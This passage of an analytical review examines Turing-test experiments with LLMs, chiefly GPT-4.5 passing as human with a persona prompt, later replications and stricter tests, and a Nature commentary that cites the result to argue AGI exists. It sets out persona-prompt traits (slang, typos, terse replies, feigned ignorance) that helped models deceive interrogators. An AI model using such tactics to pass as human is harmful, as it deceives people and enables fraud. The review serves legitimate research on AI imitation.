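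GPT-4.5 also had a prompt telling it how to act, which had already worked well in the exploratory study, while the human witnesses had only the rules. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model's score if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

They argue that an interrogator has no direct access to humanlikeness, and instead compares each witness with mental models of how humans and AI behave. A machine can therefore beat a person by matching the interrogator's model of a human more closely, or the model of an AI less closely. This account makes predictions that can be checked against other evidence.

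If this explanation is right, real people should often fail to match the interrogator's idea of a human, even with no machine beside them. This happened in "Human or Not?", a large online game that Jones and Bergen describe in their 2023 paper. Players talking to a real person recognised them as human 73% of the time, so they mistook real people for bots more than a quarter of the time. The match with GPT-4.5's 73% is a coincidence.

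People should also sometimes rate a machine above humans when they don't have to choose between them. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 109 undergraduates transcripts from the 2023 experiment, each with a single witness. The readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time and real people 58% of the time. The interrogators who had held the conversations judged the same GPT-4 witness to be human less often, 51% of the time in this sample. When GPT-4 was asked to judge the transcripts, it showed a larger gap than the readers, rating the GPT-4 witness human 71% of the time and real people 35%.

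*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) had already suggested that AIs can seem more human than humans, but its evidence is weaker. Human judges labelled a chatbot called Blenderbot as human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI. When AIs talked to people, the judges labelled Blenderbot as human 49% of the time and the people as human 68% of the time.

If GPT-4.5 merely confused interrogators, the confident ones should still have been right at least as often as the others, but they could do worse if interrogators were applying a mistaken idea of what a human is like. Jones and Bergen found that greater confidence went with greater accuracy for ELIZA and GPT-4o, but with lower accuracy for GPT-4.5 with the persona.

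The account also implies that the transcripts contain signs of the machine that interrogators overlooked or misread. Hasan and colleagues looked for such signs in the 557 longer games, in which interrogators were right 55% of the time. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, was right 65% of the time when given the same pairs of conversations. The researchers then condensed GPT-5's reasons into 32 traits, had it rate every conversation on each trait from 1 to 5, and trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether the witness was human. The statistical model was right 77% of the time on conversations held back from its training.

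The comparison isn't quite fair to the interrogators, because the statistical model learned from games with known answers, while they got no feedback until all their games were over. The 557 games also include all the machines, so the 77% may not apply to GPT-4.5 with the persona. But the trait weights are suggestive. In a smaller version of the model, brief, casual replies and small typos count in favour of a human. Slang and natural follow-up questions, both of which the persona prompt called for, count slightly against one, other things being equal. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that individual weights are hard to interpret when traits overlap this much.

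The clearest case of a misread sign comes from Finland, where Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. After each question, the interrogator said which witness seemed human and why. One interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness said to worry less about what others think and to do what you like even if it's a bit embarrassing. The second recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the first, citing a missing comma and a colloquial verb form rather than the advice.

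Segersven and Henttonen present this as typical of a strategy that misled people. Interrogators cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier research of this kind, where people posed as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. Relying on it was therefore sensible, but it fails with an LLM, which can write colloquially on request.

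Segersven and Henttonen blame outdated beliefs about what AI can do. But in the San Diego study, neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how accurate an interrogator was, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Perhaps regular users learn to recognise a chatbot's default manner, which a persona hides.

The evidence therefore supports Jones and Bergen's account of what interrogators were doing. Their other reply, that one person might also regularly beat another, is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by running games with two human witnesses and seeing whether some people win about three-quarters of them. If a fair number do, GPT-4.5's score is within the normal human range. If almost nobody does, the model was doing something that real people don't, and its success would look more like an exaggeration of human traits than an accurate imitation.

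### Who deserves the credit?

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one prompt and 73% with another, so it is reasonable to ask whether the people who wrote the better prompt deserve credit for the wins. In their preprint, Jones and Bergen called this "a distinction without a difference" and pointed out that ELIZA's wins belong to its programmers in the same sense.

The phrase is gone from the published paper, where Jones and Bergen argue the point more carefully. Every AI system needs some instructions, and an LLM with none would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and nobody would draw a different conclusion from its success. But they now add that the shorter prompt's failure is significant. The models had been told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, but they still couldn't work out how.

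Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but have "not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". Rahimov and colleagues go further and object that "Human or Not?" gave its bots ready-made personalities, slang and deliberate delays, and so measured how well the deception worked instead of the machine's own ability to converse like a human. They say the 2024 test by Jones and Bergen had the same flaw, and the objection applies equally to the persona prompt.

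The prompt alone can't explain GPT-4.5's result, because LLaMa played the same character from the same instructions and scored lower. Without the persona, the two models were about level, with LLaMa on 38% and GPT-4.5 on 36%. With it, LLaMa rose to 56% and GPT-4.5 to 73%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The persona therefore added about twice as many points to GPT-4.5's score as to LLaMa's. The prompt described what sort of person to be, but the model had to produce that person's answers to questions nobody had foreseen.

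Hasan and colleagues later tested parts of the argument by trying to train models to seem more human. They generated seven patient–doctor dialogues for each of 1,800 invented patients, rated the dialogues using their trait scores, and trained open models to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Then 69 people played doctors and chatted with two simulated patients at a time, choosing the one that seemed more human. A trained version of Qwen2.5-14B won 62% of its comparisons, the untrained version won 54%, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, won 34%.

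Jones and Bergen cite this research to support their claim that training could replace the prompt, but it supports the claim only in part. Training made the model somewhat better at playing a character. The trained model scored eight points higher than the untrained one, on little more than 200 comparisons each. But every chatbot still had a persona prompt describing the patient it was to play, and no real people competed as patients.

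The Finnish experiment bears more directly on Bergen's remark. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write the persona. They described the experiment to it, asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The resulting prompt is much like the one from San Diego. It describes a student or working adult between 18 and 35 who chats casually, writes short and sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details and can be evasive or sarcastic. It also warns against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval.

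With this prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 passed: 17 interrogators identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. So a newer model could work out how to seem human, at least when asked to do so as a separate task. It may have had help from published accounts of prompts that had worked before. Matching the length of the answers also removed one clue. With so few interrogators, the true rate of correct verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

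Whether GPT-4.5 or the people who wrote its prompt deserve the credit doesn't matter for assessing the risk of fraud, since a fraudster can copy a prompt, but it matters a good deal for claims about the model's own abilities. In March 2025, GPT-4.5 could convincingly imitate a person but needed people to choose the persona. The Finnish result suggests that this was a temporary limitation of the models or prompts of the time.

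### A test of humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part in GPT-4.5's result but argue that it can't fully explain it. The model's reliance on a persona raises the suspicion that it won through superficial tricks, such as dropping its full stops. But in a three-party test, the machine has to seem more human than a real person, and they write that a model "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

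That argument is weaker than it looks. To beat a real person, the machine only has to write messages the interrogator likes better, and punctuation and slang can decide that if interrogators judge by them. The Finnish interrogators often did. LLaMa's much lower score is better evidence, because LLaMa had the same instructions about punctuation and slang as GPT-4.5. Something beyond those instructions separated the two models, though it may only have been that GPT-4.5 was better at the same style.

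Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness, or how well a witness fits an interrogator's idea of how a human behaves. They stated this as fact in the preprint, but in the published version they call it one interpretation, which covers the objections about gullible interrogators and superficial cues. They think intelligence may have been the main obstacle to seeming human in 1950, which is why Turing's examples involve chess and poetry. Computers have since become good at such tasks, and people now look for other signs that a witness is human.

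GPT-4o without a persona is vastly more capable than ELIZA, yet both won a little over a fifth of their games. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test includes the explicit aim "not to appear intelligent or helpful". GPT-4.5 also seemed human only in a general way. *Identity from the Outside* observes that passing as an invented character to strangers for a few minutes differs from passing as a particular person.

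If the test measures fit with people's expectations, its results should change as those expectations do, even when the machine stays the same. The undergraduates who read GPT-4's transcripts for Rathi and colleagues showed early signs of this. Their accuracy rose as they read more transcripts, although nobody told them the answers. Many said they first looked for formal language and correct grammar as signs of a machine, but later looked for too much slang.

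## Whether the result holds with longer conversations and stricter tests

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games in conversations of about four minutes, and interrogators earned no bonus for a correct verdict. Other researchers have given interrogators more time, money or practice, and some found that people can pick out an LLM almost every time. Most of these researchers tested weaker models than GPT-4.5, so it is hard to tell whether the stricter conditions made the difference.

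### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The closest thing to a retest is a third preregistered study that Jones and Bergen added to the published version of their paper. In it, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games. Interrogators could no longer vote early, so every game lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages instead of 8, enough to pursue several subjects.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. LLaMa had the same persona as before, and ELIZA again served as the check. The table compares the win rates with those from the five-minute study on Prolific.

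| Machine witness | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 75.5% (111 of 147) | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59.3% (89 of 150) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 55.6% (84 of 151) |
| ELIZA | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 16.8% (16 of 95) |

Both LLMs passed, since interrogators did no better than guessing against either. Interrogators probably picked GPT-5 as the human more often than the real person, but not by much. Its win rate was 59%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 67%. The P value for exceeding 50% was 0.023, which the ordinary Bonferroni correction for two models doubles to about 0.05. LLaMa, at 56%, could easily have only tied.

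GPT-5's win rate was 16 points below GPT-4.5's on Prolific, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. GPT-5 may be worse at playing this character, or longer games may be harder for any machine. The study can't separate these explanations because the model and the time limit changed together, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues observe in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026).

LLaMa and ELIZA were tested at both lengths, and their win rates were 9 and 11 percentage points lower, respectively, in the longer games. Either fall alone could be chance (P is about 0.1 for each), but both together are less likely to be (P is about 0.02), so the extra time seems to have helped interrogators a little. If GPT-4.5's odds of winning had shrunk in the same proportion as LLaMa's or ELIZA's, it would have won between 62% and 68% of 15-minute games. This rough estimate, based on small samples of different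 people, suggests that GPT-4.5 would have stayed ahead of its human rivals by a smaller margin.

The five-minute games give a hint in the same direction. Interrogators who took longer were more often right about LLaMa, but they were more often wrong about ELIZA, and across all the machines game length made no significant difference. These correlations are hard to interpret because interrogators could stop when they liked. Someone who recognises ELIZA immediately will vote early, which leaves the long games to people who are unsure. In the 15-minute study, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy.

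### Earlier scores in easier tests

LLMs had already been doing well in the two-party test. GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of its games in 2024, and GPT-4o reached 77% in a later replication with undergraduates. Temtsin and colleagues count 100 games for GPT-4 and 63 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o scored 77% in a two-party test, higher than GPT-4.5's 73%, but it did not have to beat a real person. In the later study's three-party games, it won only 22% of the time. Both the new format and GPT-4o's lack of a persona there contributed to the drop. In the two-party test, its prompt described someone young and "kind of sassy" who was bad at maths and happy to admit not knowing things. Temtsin and colleagues compare this character to Eugene Goostman, whose supposed age of 13 may have made judges more forgiving.

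Machines did worse in earlier tests. In the online game "Human or Not?", players who chatted with a bot for two minutes failed to recognise it about 40% of the time. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019 with games of 5 to 25 minutes, never awarded its silver medal, which was reserved for a program that could fool half the judges in a three-party test.

### A test with no time limit

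Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result to Jones and Bergen in an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Temtsin's team was trying to meet Turing's specifications for the test. Diane Proudfoot, a member of the team, had maintained before the GPT-4.5 result that no reported test had met those specifications.

Participants came to the university in person. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each witness, and the human witness sat in another room. After a warm-up with a dummy chatbot, the interrogator could question both witnesses for as long as they liked, and then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Nobody played more than once. The machine witness was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

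Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, so its win rate was 3%. The games took 14 minutes on average.

The researchers also ran 37 games of the kind Turing described first, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16, so the men fooled them 57% of the time. (One sentence in the paper swaps the scores of the two kinds of game, but the abstract and the statistics agree on these.) Turing had asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with such a man, so this experiment provides the pass mark his paper didn't specify. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it. GPT-4.5's 73% would exceed it, even allowing for the uncertainty in a sample of 37, although this compares five-minute online games in America with unhurried ones in a New Zealand laboratory.

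Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of LLMs passing the Turing test are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Their data give little support to that suggestion. Across both kinds of game, only 4 of 74 ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all four. The length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right. This is weak evidence either way, since interrogators chose when to stop and almost all identified the computer. But the machines passed in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, which lasted slightly longer than the average game in Temtsin's study.

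The choice of model can't be the only explanation, though it is a more obvious one. GPT-4o, from the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, won 22% of its five-minute games in San Diego without a persona. If GPT-4-Turbo had been equally convincing, it would have had only about a 1 in 700 chance of doing as badly as it did in Canterbury. Even ELIZA won 17% of the 15-minute games.

The prompt probably hurt GPT-4-Turbo. It told the model to pose as a student at the university and make grammatical mistakes, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences". Interrogators in San Diego often treated a casual style as a sign of a human, so formal language was likely to give the model away. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, to imitate thinking and typing. An LLM can't do that by itself, so unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies would have been another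 clue.

The interrogators may have been better too. They came in person, practised with the interface, and answered a question checking that they understood their role. They were also from the same university as the human witness, which may have helped them, as it seems to have helped the undergraduates in San Diego. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the Canterbury test was harder, but someone would have to run it on a model with a good persona to find out how much harder.

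Temtsin and colleagues advise against hurrying to repeat the test, because they describe progress in LLMs as incremental and think several more generations may have to pass before a repeat is worthwhile. That is hard to accept, since GPT-4-Turbo was already several generations old when they published this version of the paper in August 2026, and two newer OpenAI models had by then outscored real people in Turing tests in San Diego.

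### Smaller tests with weaker models

Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría's *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (2025) also describes a three-party test that ChatGPT-4 failed. The games took place over WhatsApp and lasted about seven minutes, and interrogators correctly identified the machine in 9 of 10.

According to Temtsin and colleagues, Restrepo Echavarría concluded from nine correct verdicts in ten games that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing. But 0.98%, or 10/1,024, is the probability that interrogators would get exactly nine of ten verdicts right by tossing a coin. It shows that they were probably not guessing, but it isn't the probability that the model will pass. Nine correct verdicts in ten are compatible with any detection rate from about 60% to 98%.

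Rahimov and colleagues, who criticised the San Diego study for its lack of a quiz and a bonus, tried both in an experiment of their own on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They ran the same model through an easy test and a hard one:

- In the easy test, people chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the AI, and earned a flat $0.50.
- In the hard test, they chatted for five minutes with the AI and a person side by side. The interrogator and the human witness each earned another $0.50 if the interrogator got it right. Each received instructions for only one role and had to pass a quiz on them.

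When prompted to use typos, sarcasm and personal anecdotes, the model fooled 23 of 41 people in the easy test but only 9 of 31 in the hard one, where interrogators were right 71% of the time. Without the prompt, they were right in 27 of 29 games, or 93%.

This is good evidence that passing an easy test does little to predict passing a harder one. It doesn't show what the bonus or the quiz contributed, because the two tests also differed in length and format. It also provides almost no evidence about GPT-4.5, because the model tested was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), whereas the LLaMa that tied with people in San Diego has 405 billion. A model this small would probably have lost under any conditions that let interrogators compare it with a person. With only 31 games, the true detection rate could also be anywhere from about 53%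 to 84%.

Small models did badly in a group setting as well. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time, then asked everyone which of the others were human. The agents ran on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. People were right 72% of the time, though half of those they named as human were machines.

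The agents in these rooms sent about three and a half times as many messages as the people did, and their messages were more than three times as long. They also made half as many spelling mistakes. People averaged 5.3 words a message, so the San Diego persona prompt's instruction to keep most replies under five words was close to how people write when they have three minutes and a small keyboard.

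None of the experiments in which people reliably caught the machine used a model as capable as GPT-4.5 together with a carefully chosen persona. The Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen, which used a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, with a persona, ended almost in a tie. ChatGPT 5.2 and GPT-5, both from 2025, are the newest models in these standard three-party tests.

### Judging transcripts and judging live

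In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, naming colours and holding a conversation. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided in 72,191 trials whether an answer came from a human or a machine. The details below come from the study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

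In nearly all the trials, people judged a finished answer or transcript, so the size of the study is less relevant to GPT-4.5 than it seems. In the conversation task, judges recognised people as human 66% of the time and machines as machines only 47% of the time. Longer transcripts made them slightly more accurate.

The researchers also ran a small three-party test in which the interrogator asked the questions. Here, by contrast, interrogators caught GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, every time. Its replies sometimes included a statement that it was an AI when someone asked about politics or violence, and they differed from a person's in length and timing. The researchers then tried Llama-3-70B, a stronger model, with its safeguards switched off. In 188 games, 28 interrogators didn't always catch it, but they caught it more often as the number of exchanges rose.

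This supports the suspicion that more time helps interrogators, at least when they can use it to ask questions. Someone reading a long transcript gets more text but can't ask follow-up questions. It also shows that a 100% result can quickly go out of date, since this one no longer held once a better model without safeguards was tested.

### Expertise, practice and pay

Specialists might do better than the psychology students and online workers in San Diego, and the preprint has some evidence for this. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other judges did, but they were no better at recognising human ones. They were judging finished answers, so this doesn't show how they would do if they could choose their own questions.

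Replacing lay interrogators with experts would make the test stricter but less like the one Turing wanted. He said in 1952 that jury members "should not be expert" about machines. Temtsin and colleagues followed this by barring people in computer science and philosophy from the games that involved a computer. A machine that fools the public but not experts would therefore have passed something close to Turing's test. The expert result would matter more to someone who wants to know whether the imitation has flaws that a skilled person could find.

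Practice has not reliably improved judges' accuracy. In a follow-up to the transcript study, judges first did a set of trials where they were told after each answer whether they were right. Their later scores rose slightly, but not significantly. In the San Diego study, where interrogators got no feedback during the games, only the Prolific participants improved significantly with experience.

Learning the right method may help interrogators more than general practice does. Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn the techniques that worked best in San Diego, such as jailbreaks. These techniques would probably not work for long, since developers could train models to handle them.

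Simple computer programs can also learn to detect machines. In the transcript study, classifiers trained on labelled examples beat human judges at most of the tasks, but they had seen far more examples than the people had. When the researchers cut the training down to match, the classifiers did about as well as people on conversation. The AI agents in Di Maio and colleagues' chat rooms had no training for the task and were right only 47% of the time, well below the human participants. A trained program can therefore find differences in the text that a general-purpose LLM may miss.

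Money could matter more than expertise or practice, because it can also change how the human witness behaves. If GPT-4.5 won partly because its human rivals were bored, paying them to convince the interrogator should lower its win rate. Rahimov and colleagues used the right design for this question, paying both the interrogator and the witness for a correct verdict. But they had no unpaid comparison group playing the same three-party game, and their model was too weak to test whether boredom matters. The cleanest test would have one strong model play the same game with and without the bonus.

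### Imitating a particular person

GPT-4.5 played an invented teenager, whom nobody in the experiment could have known. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator knows the person the machine is imitating.

Researchers built an LLM-based system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues took part in conversations of up to ten minutes. Each conversation had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that players couldn't tell the person from the system by asking what somebody had given them for their birthday.

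Interrogators chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over a friend who was also imitating that person in 7 of 10. Neither result differs significantly from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues note. The system won 7 of 20 rounds against the real person, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 18% to 57%, so it may have been nearly as good as the original or quite easy to spot.

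Familiarity seems to help people detect a machine. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which drew on a volunteer's private messages. People ranked possible replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The imitations failed with people who knew the volunteer but did much better with strangers. GPT-4.5 faced only strangers, although its lower score among the undergraduates, 69% against 76% on Prolific, would fit the same pattern if the gap is real.

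### Sessions that last for hours

Jones and Bergen propose tests of an hour or more, which would be closer to the conditions of a long-running fraud. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 44 minutes for each game, because 97% of their man-and-woman games finished within that time. Rahimov and colleagues would also use experienced interrogators, let both witnesses use the internet, and give them practical tasks such as building a website or preparing a presentation. A witness could not complete these tasks by being terse and claiming not to know much.

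A well-known bet already has terms of this kind. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. The test has three judges, three human witnesses and one machine. Each judge interviews every witness for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the witnesses by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

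A two-hour interview is eight times as long as the longest games in San Diego, so GPT-4.5's 73% is weak evidence of how a machine would do in one. The persona that worked in 2025 might well be a handicap, because an introvert who answers in five words and doesn't know much would seem suspicious over two hours. But with only three judges, a machine could pass by luck. If each judge had a 30% chance of taking a certain machine for a human, it would still convince two or more of them about 22% of the time, and would then fail only if it fell short on the ranking.

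## How the Nature commentary uses the result to argue that AGI exists

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, begin with Turing's question, offer GPT-4.5's 73% as the first sign that the answer is yes, and conclude that AGI already exists. The figure has the most prominent place in the article, but the argument that follows makes little use of it and depends mainly on how LLMs perform in mathematics competitions, doctoral exams and other demanding tasks.

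### The authors and their article

The Nature commentary is by Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher of science; Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist; and David Danks, who works on the ethics and policy of AI. Johnson says all four work at UC San Diego, though Daily Nous lists Danks at the University of Virginia. Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests, also work at UC San Diego but did not write the commentary.

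The four authors discussed AGI for about a year before agreeing on a conclusion. *Nature* invited the article and published it as a Comment, a format for opinion. It contains no new experiments. Martin Peterson, who found it convincing, reminded readers of Daily Nous that it was "a comment, not a peer-reviewed paper". In five pages the authors explain what general intelligence is, survey the evidence and answer ten objections, so each objection gets only a few sentences.

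### What the authors mean by general intelligence

Chen and colleagues start from the common informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They work from clear cases rather than an exact definition, because they think any precise threshold would be arbitrary. Humans have general intelligence, for example, while a pocket calculator lacks it even though it is good at arithmetic. They also use imaginary cases, such as aliens and oracles, to help decide which human traits matter.

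The Nature commentary assumes without argument that humans have general intelligence. Some people think that nothing has it, not even humans, but the commentary sets this view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

General intelligence, as they use the term, requires breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, beyond a superficial acquaintance. How much of each is enough depends on what an individual person can do, and this leads the authors to reject four requirements that people often place on AGI:

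- **Perfection.** Even experts make mistakes and have gaps in their knowledge.
- **Universality.** Nobody can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** The human brain is only one way of producing intelligence.
- **Superintelligence.** A system doesn't have to surpass people to be as generally intelligent as they are.

Comparing a machine with one person makes the standard for AGI much easier to meet, because the machine then needs only a reasonable spread of abilities. If "almost all the tasks a human can do" instead meant everything that some human somewhere can do, a machine would have to match the best number theorists, physicists and novelists all at once, which no person could do.

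A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks the Nature commentary sets the bar too low. LLMs have far more data, memory and energy than any individual, so the commenter would expect more of them. One possible answer is that the commentary is about what a system can do, whatever resources it needs. It makes a similar point about learning, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. That seems a fair answer if the question is whether AGI exists, though the commenter's complaint has more force when judging how impressive LLMs are.

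Critics say that an LLM can't be generally intelligent without a body, which the authors call an anthropocentric bias. They point out that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it could communicate only by radio. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the authors start by measuring machines against what humans can do. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, the alien might be intelligent and still fall short of AGI as they first describe it.

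Story's objection shows that the commentary's working definition of AGI is narrower than its opening description. The working definition is roughly the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that a person could do through a screen. It is reasonable to ask whether AI has this ability, and Turing similarly kept physical abilities out of his game. But someone who says that AGI must be able to cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen is asking about a wider set of tasks, not misunderstanding the evidence.

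The Nature commentary also says that intelligence doesn't require independent goals. It compares an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked.

*Turing cycles* doubts that "human-level intelligence", the phrase in the commentary's title, refers to a single thing. It treats human intelligence as many interrelated abilities, so a machine can be at human level in some and not in others. Chen and colleagues' discussion of breadth and depth allows for this, since a system can qualify with an uneven set of abilities, but the yes-or-no question in their title does not.

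### From behaviour to general intelligence

We judge whether other people understand something by their conversation and how they solve problems, since we can't look inside their heads. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. "No single test is definitive," they write, "but evidence accumulates." They sort the evidence into three levels.

| Level | Typical evidence | Do current LLMs meet it, according to the authors? |
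|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation, simple reasoning | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal scores at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical work | Yes |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed, and not required |

The Nature commentary does not require AGI to reach the superhuman level, because hardly any human does. If general intelligence required producing a scientific revolution, almost no one would have it.

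Put together, the argument has six steps:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. Having it means having enough breadth and depth of ability, by the standard of an individual person.
3. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, and we should treat machines the same way.
4. Current LLMs perform at the Turing-test level and the expert level.
5. The best explanation of this performance is that they have general intelligence.
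6. So AGI exists.

The fifth step is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to get from symptoms to a disease. Its strength depends on how well rival explanations account for the same evidence. One rival is that an LLM has stored the answers, and another, the "stochastic parrot" view, is that it recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. A good score on an old school exam does little to exclude either, because the exam and its answers may have been in the training data. A correct solution to a mathematical problem that nobody had published is much harder to explain in these ways. According to Mindplex's article on the commentary, *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the commentary uses this kind of example to answer the "stochastic parrot" objection.

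The hardest and newest tasks therefore provide most of the evidence. Philosophers have objected that no amount of good behaviour can establish general intelligence, but even someone who accepts the inference from behaviour to intelligence should ask how much each piece of evidence supports it.

### Where the 73 percent fits

The commentary describes "Turing-test level" as passing school exams, holding an adequate conversation and doing simple reasoning, which is roughly what one would expect of somebody with a basic education. The description doesn't mention a win rate, although the name suggests that a system reaches the level by passing a Turing test.

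The San Diego results show that a model's win rate is a poor measure of whether it has reached the Turing-test level. GPT-4o met that level as the commentary describes it, yet it won no more of its games than ELIZA did. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when its prompt changed, though its knowledge and reasoning ability stayed the same.

The 73 percent figure gives some support to the part about conversation, since a model that kept losing track of what was said could hardly have beaten real people. But the authors ask only for an *adequate* conversation, and an afternoon spent talking with a chatbot is better evidence of that than a game with four messages in each direction.

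Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives a reason to take conversation more seriously. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that he thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. To predict the next word of any text, an LLM has to learn a good deal about the world. Musser notes that human language is different, since people with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

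If Blaise Agüera y Arcas is right, the ability to talk sensibly about anything is strong evidence of generality, but it doesn't follow that the 73 percent result is. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had arrived in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, well before any LLM had beaten people in a three-party test. They pointed to the range of things LLMs could do without direct training, and compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and clumsy but could run any program. A machine could be general in this sense and still be easy to tell from a person.

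### What the opening leaves out

Chen and colleagues cite the 73% without mentioning the persona prompt or the five-minute limit. They do say that GPT-4.5 did better than actual humans, which is true of its side-by-side games. A reader who knows nothing else about the experiment will probably think that people questioned the ordinary GPT-4.5 for as long as they liked and couldn't tell it from a human.

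A fuller sentence would have included both of GPT-4.5's win rates in short games, 73% when it played an introverted 19-year-old and 36% when it had no character to play. The result would still have been remarkable, but readers would have wondered what the character had to do with general intelligence, which is an awkward question to raise at the start of a short article.

There is a case for leaving out the 36%. If the question is what a machine *can* do, its best performance matters more than its average one, and the prompt may have brought out an ability that GPT-4.5 already had. But it then matters which ability that was. Much of the persona prompt asked for short, casual replies and an unwillingness to show knowledge, while the commentary's case for AGI depends on LLMs knowing and solving a great deal.

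### The argument without the figure

All six steps of the commentary's argument would remain without the 73% result, because none of them mentions a Turing test that took place. The first three are about the concept of general intelligence and how people recognise it, and the last two are about explanation and what follows from it. The fourth needs evidence of performance, and the commentary has plenty that doesn't come from Jones and Bergen.

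Deleting the expert-level evidence would weaken the argument far more. The authors would be left with school exams, ordinary conversation, simple reasoning and a high score in a five-minute Turing test. The Turing test couldn't make up for the loss, because they accept that no single test is definitive, and the school exams are the evidence that the memorisation hypothesis explains most easily.

The commentary's argument might even be neater without the 73 percent figure. The olympiad gold medals in mathematics were not GPT-4.5's work. Newer models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, several months after the Turing test. If the yardstick is an individual person, one system should have all the abilities, just as one wouldn't show that somebody is an all-rounder by citing her chess and her sister's piano playing. This isn't a serious problem for the argument, because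 the newer models could also hold a conversation. But to show that one system has the whole range, the commentary needs evidence of those models' conversational ability, which it could have given without GPT-4.5.

The 73% result is only a small part of the commentary's argument. Objections that the San Diego test was too short or that the persona was a trick therefore don't refute the commentary, and accepting the result in full doesn't commit a reader to the rest of the argument.

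### Is Turing's own standard met?

Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, and they say in passing that these include Turing's own. The 73 percent figure matters most to this claim about Turing's standard, which would need a different defense if no machine had passed a Turing test.

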